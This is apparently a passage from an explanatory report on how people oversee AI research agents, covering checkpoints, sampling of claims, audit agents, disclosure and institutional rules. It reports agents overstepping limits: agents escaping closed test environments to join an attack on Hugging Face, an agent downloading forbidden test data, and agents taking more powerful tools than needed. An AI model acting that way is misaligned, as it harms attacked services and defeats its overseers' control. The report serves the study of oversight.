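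A third agent turned these findings into a six-page comment in the style of a journal article. In it, the agent misinterpreted a calculation it had run on vibrations in the material, and it didn't notice the mistake when it reread the finished comment. A human reviewer found the mistake by reading the text.

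## What oversight do people need to provide?

Overseeing a research agent takes much more work than reading an assistant's answer to a single question before using it. The person running the agent has to set the question and the limits, approve steps that are costly or hard to undo, check a sample of the trace, and rerun the key results. They also have to judge what the results mean and whether they are new, and take responsibility for them. Experiments suggest that people can improve an agent's work, but the largest experiment used old models, and people miss many errors when they check.

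### Before and during a run

People can do much of the oversight before the agent starts. In the minimum-wage project, the researcher can write down which workers, states and years to study, which estimate is the main one, and what to do if data are missing. If the agent then reports a striking effect among teenagers in three states, the researcher can see that this was not the planned analysis and treat it as an idea to test on other data.

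Researchers also have to limit what their agents can access. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal cybersecurity tests had reached the internet from their closed test environments. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who recount the attack, gave their own agents full access to the computer they ran on, and admit they thought too little about security. They advise others to run agents on a separate machine, give them only the passwords they need, and keep them away from live systems.

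Denying an agent access to tools it doesn't need is a stronger safeguard than telling it to be careful. Ding and colleagues cite research in which agents routinely chose more powerful tools than the task required, and written instructions only partly prevented this.

During the run, a person should approve steps that are expensive or irreversible, such as ordering chemicals, sending private data to an outside service or publishing a result. A harness can enforce this with checkpoints, where the work stops until a person approves the next step. If there were too many checkpoints, few people would keep reading carefully. Approving 1,000 steps at a minute each would take almost 17 hours.

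*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Stanford University and other institutions that stops for human input only between rounds of research. In each round, the agent tests one hypothesis and chooses the analyses itself. A scientist then reviews the results and accepts, edits or replaces the next hypothesis. An astronomer used the system for 16 rounds, in which the agent tried 190 versions of a model, and reported that working this way reduced "approval fatigue".

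People can't rely on agents to stop and ask questions. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, gave an agent running GPT-5-mini, a small model, ten research tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. Even when encouraged to use the tool, the agent asked only one question across all ten tasks. When something it needed was missing, it tended to make an assumption. When instructed to ask a question before every action, it asked 92, and its average score was 0.24, compared with 0.39 without the tool. But the only reply it got was an automatic message telling it to continue, so the test measured the effect of interruptions without the benefit of real answers. A stronger model might also ask better questions.

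Some systems give people little chance to step in. Emami and colleagues classified 19 systems by the main way people give them feedback. In seven, including Kosmos, people mainly comment on the finished product.

### Checking a sample of the claims

After a run, people rarely have time to check everything, but a random sample can put a limit on how common errors are. Suppose an agent's output contains 1,000 claims. The researcher picks 30 at random, checks each one against the trace and the sources, and finds no errors. If a share r of all the claims is wrong, the chance of a clean sample is

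(1 − r)³⁰

Setting this chance to 5%, as in the earlier calculation for the Purdue drafts, gives the limit at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If a researcher checks 30 claims and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%, which would mean more than 90 wrong claims. When no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked. To bring that limit down to 1%, the researcher would need to check about 300 claims without finding an error. At ten minutes per claim, that would take 50 hours instead of five.

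The calculation assumes that the researcher recognizes every error in the sample. If they catch only a third, the limit is three times as high, and 30 clean checks are consistent with an error rate of about 28%. It also assumes that the researcher picks the claims at random. Thirty claims from the opening pages, or 30 that the agent suggests, could be much more reliable than the rest.

Sampling works badly when important errors are rare. In the earlier screening example, a program sorted 10,000 records, of which 100 were relevant, and rejected about 9,700. If a reviewer read 300 of the rejected records and found no relevant study, up to 1% of the rejected records could still be relevant, which is about 97 of the 100 relevant studies. A better test is whether the program keeps studies that the reviewer already knows are relevant.

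A random sample may also leave out the claim that matters most. The researcher in the minimum-wage project should therefore check every claim that the conclusion depends on and sample only the others. She or he should rerun the main regression from the original data, in a new folder so that leftover files can't affect it, and confirm that the wage variable matches its description in the report. Trying another reasonable comparison group would be a stronger test than a plain rerun, which repeats any mistake in the design.

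### Judging what a result means

Even when an agent's calculations are correct, someone who knows the subject may need to correct its work. An economist used DiscoveryAgent to describe who pays how much for home insurance in Florida, but the agent kept trying to show what caused the changes in cost. The economist had to correct it repeatedly between rounds.

A biologist had a different problem with the same system. In one round, the agent had to identify families of related genes, and it grouped them by the first letters of their names. It treated all the genes starting with "CD" as related, although "CD" is only a naming convention for molecules on the surface of cells. The mistake undermined that round's conclusion, and the team found it only in a later audit. Checking that the code ran and the numbers matched would not have revealed it.

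Experts also need to judge whether the work is new. Emami and colleagues cite a review in which experts found noticeable plagiarism in 36% of papers generated by language models and AI scientist systems. A specialist can recognize an existing idea that has been reworded, which a search for matching text may miss.

### Does human involvement improve the results?

The largest experiment on human involvement comes from the Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who check published social science. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team tried to reproduce the results of a published article and find errors in it. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some let it lead with minimal guidance.

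Teams without AI and AI-assisted teams were about equally successful at reproducing results, and both did better than AI-led teams. Teams without AI found the most major errors, and AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more per team than AI-led teams. AI-led teams were also the worst at proposing and running robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under other reasonable choices of method.

Random assignment makes this good evidence about the tools of the time, which were assistants like ChatGPT. The results were public by January 2025, though a journal didn't publish them until May 2026, as *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026). Agents have improved greatly at this kind of task since then. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computational results, the best score for the hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025,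 according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) makes the same case for social science. An AI-led team today would probably do much better at reproduction, but it's unclear whether it would find as many major errors as people do.

In a newer comparison, from November 2026, Queen and colleagues had DiscoveryAgent predict how changes to a protein affect what it does, once with a scientist steering it and once without. Across 217 sets of laboratory measurements, the median correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.551 for the steered run and 0.531 for the autonomous run. The steered run did better on 134 of the sets. The scientist had directed the agent to learn the effects of mutations directly from the measurements, whereas the autonomous run combined the scores of existing models.

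This gain may not have come from the scientist's steering. The steered run used Claude Opus 4.6 to write and run code for its first eight rounds, while the autonomous run used Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model. In the same study, a simpler coding agent scored 0.530 with Opus and 0.505 with Sonnet. That difference is larger than the apparent gain from steering DiscoveryAgent. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that the models and research budgets differed, so they don't attribute the whole advantage to steering. The comparison also included only one steered run and one autonomous run.

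A third study, *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. Its test had only 20 runs per condition, too few to estimate precisely how well people and AI complement each other.

Gusev and Bernal Neira concluded from working with their swarms of agents that their own involvement mostly made the agents stop and wait. With their earlier tools, they had directed the research, suggested papers and checked each result before the work moved on. Once they stepped back, the agents produced more in a day than the supervised tools ever had.

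This account is a believable description of speed, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the models and software had also changed. It also counts output that nobody had fully reviewed. At three working days for each potential paper and experimental proposal, which the Purdue team considers short for a careful check, the review would take about 160 working days. The team saved time by not checking during the runs, but clearing the resulting backlog would use up some of that time.

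These findings are easier to reconcile if the timing of human involvement matters more than the amount. Waiting for a person at every step slows the agent down, but a brief intervention at the right moment can save days. Fourteen hours into the six-day test on detecting shifted data, the agent had given up on all its ideas. An expert checking in then could have told it that its tests were too weak.

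The person also needs to know something the agent doesn't. Emami and colleagues describe a complexity theorist who wrote up a theorem with Gemini 3 Pro in eight rounds of prompts. The theorist corrected a false assumption in one step of the proof and noticed that the draft left out relevant earlier work. A user without that expertise might have approved both faults. Emami and colleagues also cite research finding that people and AI working together rarely outperform the better of the two alone, so adding a person doesn't necessarily improve the result.

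### What human checkers miss

Human review is much less reliable than its reputation suggests. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts, and training helped little. Checking one claim against its source should be easier than finding faults in a whole manuscript, but these trials are a reason not to treat a reviewer's approval as proof that a paper is correct.

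Better tools may help people find errors in AI-written papers. Queen and colleagues planted 36 errors in a paper that their system had written and gave eight people an hour each to find them. Four people had the paper and the code. The other four also had the saved record of the run and an "audit agent", an AI system that could search the record and answer questions about it. People with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors, and those without it found 0.25.

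The difference is large, but the people without the audit agent weren't allowed to use any AI tools, so a general coding assistant might have given them much of the same benefit. The groups were also very small. Even people with the audit agent found fewer than one in ten of the planted errors in an hour, although the team had already removed the most obvious ones.

People are also likely to trust an AI system too much when it is usually right. A researcher who has approved 50 good regressions from an agent may barely look at the next one. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an experiment with 758 business consultants in which those who used a language model did much better on tasks the model could handle, but worse on a task of similar difficulty that it couldn't. The danger is greater because a wrong answer can look as polished as a right one.

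Relying too much on AI could also make people worse at checking its work over time. Emami and colleagues cite a study in which dependence on AI coding assistants reduced people's understanding of the concepts behind the code. Similarly, a student who always uses an agent to run regressions may not learn to recognize a bad regression. This is a reason for junior researchers to do some analyses themselves, even when an agent would be faster.

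Requiring a person to sign off on every result doesn't solve these problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that people whose careers depended on how many reviews they completed would be tempted to approve work they hadn't read. Nobody else could tell, because "from the outside a signature looks the same as a review". A record of what the person checked, and how, would be more informative than a signature.

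### Overseeing a hundred papers at once

An agent system can produce papers faster than one person can read them. Starting on 12 February 2026, the FARS system wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or roughly one every two and a half hours. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) present a tool for overseeing this kind of output and try it on the first 103 FARS papers.

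The tool displays the papers as dots on a map, with similar papers close together. A dot's colour shows the paper's score from an automated reviewer, and its size shows how much the paper differs from the others. Other views show which criticisms often occur together, how topics change over time, and which fields get better scores. A researcher can use these views to find recurring problems and decide which papers to read first. In this collection, weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and poor statistical testing were more common in papers with low scores.

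Finding a problem that recurs across dozens of papers is useful, because someone may be able to fix it once in the system that writes them. The map is weaker as a guide to individual papers. About three-quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, so the scores do little to separate them. The scores and criticisms also come from an AI reviewer, so a fault it misses won't appear on the map. The tool measures novelty only against the other papers in the collection, so a paper repeating a result from 1990 could look highly original. Pal and Mueller present the tool as a way to set priorities and say that it doesn't validate claims. People who use it should still read some papers chosen at random, including ones that look unremarkable.

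### What builders need to disclose

To check an agent's work, people need a record of what it did. During an autonomous run on proteins, DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data from the internet, although its instructions forbade this. An audit agent searched the saved record and found the round in which it happened. The team restored the project to its state before that round, tightened the restrictions and reran the later rounds. With only the final report, the team might not have noticed the problem, and without the saved state it would have had to start over.

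Ding and colleagues' audit of 24 working systems showed that few builders release that much. The audit found that 83% had released code but didn't test whether the code ran, so the share of systems that outsiders could rerun may be lower. The checklist below, shown with the audit's results, covers five disclosures that the auditors measured and three more that they recommend.

| Disclosure | Minimum evidence | Share of the 24 systems |
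|---|---|---|
| Where people stepped in | A list of every such point | 88% |
| Code | A repository that others can run | 83% |
| How the builders selected results | The number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them | 67% |
| Seeds or traces | Enough to rerun the work | 38% |
| Novelty check | The method, with a sample that someone has verified | 38% |
| Strength of the comparison | Where the baseline method came from and how much effort went into tuning it | Not measured |
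| Independent review | A reviewer separate from the system that made the claim | Not measured |
| Hypotheses stated in advance | A time-stamped record | Not measured |

Ding and colleagues set a fairly strict standard for these items. Code should come with the data, scripts and software environment needed to rerun the result. A trace should include the prompts, tool calls, model and outputs, and a few selected screenshots don't qualify. A novelty check should name the literature the system searched, and a model's own opinion that an idea is new counts as weak evidence.

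The number of attempts is especially useful to readers and takes almost no effort to report. If the minimum-wage agent ran 40 regressions and reported only one, readers who know this will give a p-value of 0.03 much less weight.

### Rules that institutions have adopted

Most existing rules hold people responsible for work that AI helped to produce. In 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which set standards for evidence reviews, published a joint position on AI. It makes review authors responsible for the content of their reviews and for the decision to use AI. They must be able to show that AI didn't compromise the review's methods, and must report any use of AI to make or suggest judgments, such as which studies to include.

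Journals similarly exclude AI tools from the list of authors and require people to disclose using them, as Gusev and Bernal Neira note. A person has to be accountable for the work because a model can't answer a critic's questions years later or lose its reputation over a false claim. But disclosure alone reveals little, since "We used AI for data analysis" could describe an assistant that fixed one line of code or an agent that chose every regression.

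STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its submission rules for 2027. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, and every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

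The video is a sensible test of whether an author understands the paper, though someone can explain a false proof fluently. The cap limits how many papers one person can submit, but not the total. In November 2026, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as recent editions received.

Rules that make researchers responsible assume they know how to check the work. In *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools but only 27% felt adequately trained in them. They call for shared standards and for "speed bumps", meaning time for scientists to discuss where AI belongs in research before its use becomes routine. Both proposals are reasonable, but standards tied to a particular model may be out of date by the time institutions agree on them.

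### Matching oversight to the stakes

How much oversight a result needs depends on what happens if it is wrong and whether anything other than a person's judgment can expose the error. A mistake in a list of drug candidates may lead to one failed experiment, while a mistake in a patient's dose could kill someone. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, some software teams already work on this principle, with a person reviewing the changes that seem risky and tests and AI reviewers handling the others.

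| Work | External check available | What a person still needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a known conjecture | A proof assistant | Confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture |
| Faster computer program | Tests on new data | Keep the test data away from the agent and rerun the final version |
| Screening papers for a review | Studies already known to be relevant | Set clear criteria and see whether the program keeps those studies |
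| Minimum-wage estimate | A rerun of the code, which can't test the design | Approve the design in advance, rerun the main estimate and judge whether the states are comparable |
| New use for a drug | Laboratory experiments, then clinical trials | Approve each experiment, have another laboratory repeat the result, and take responsibility for any risk to patients |

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that each field decide which results it will accept after a mechanical check, which after agents have judged them, and which only after a person has understood them. Experts would regularly check random samples of the results agents had accepted and publish the error rate. If agents made no more mistakes than people on a type of result, the field could rely on them more for it, and return to human review if a later sample was worse. The field would have to measure the error rate again with each new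 model, since a model that is better on average may fail in different places.
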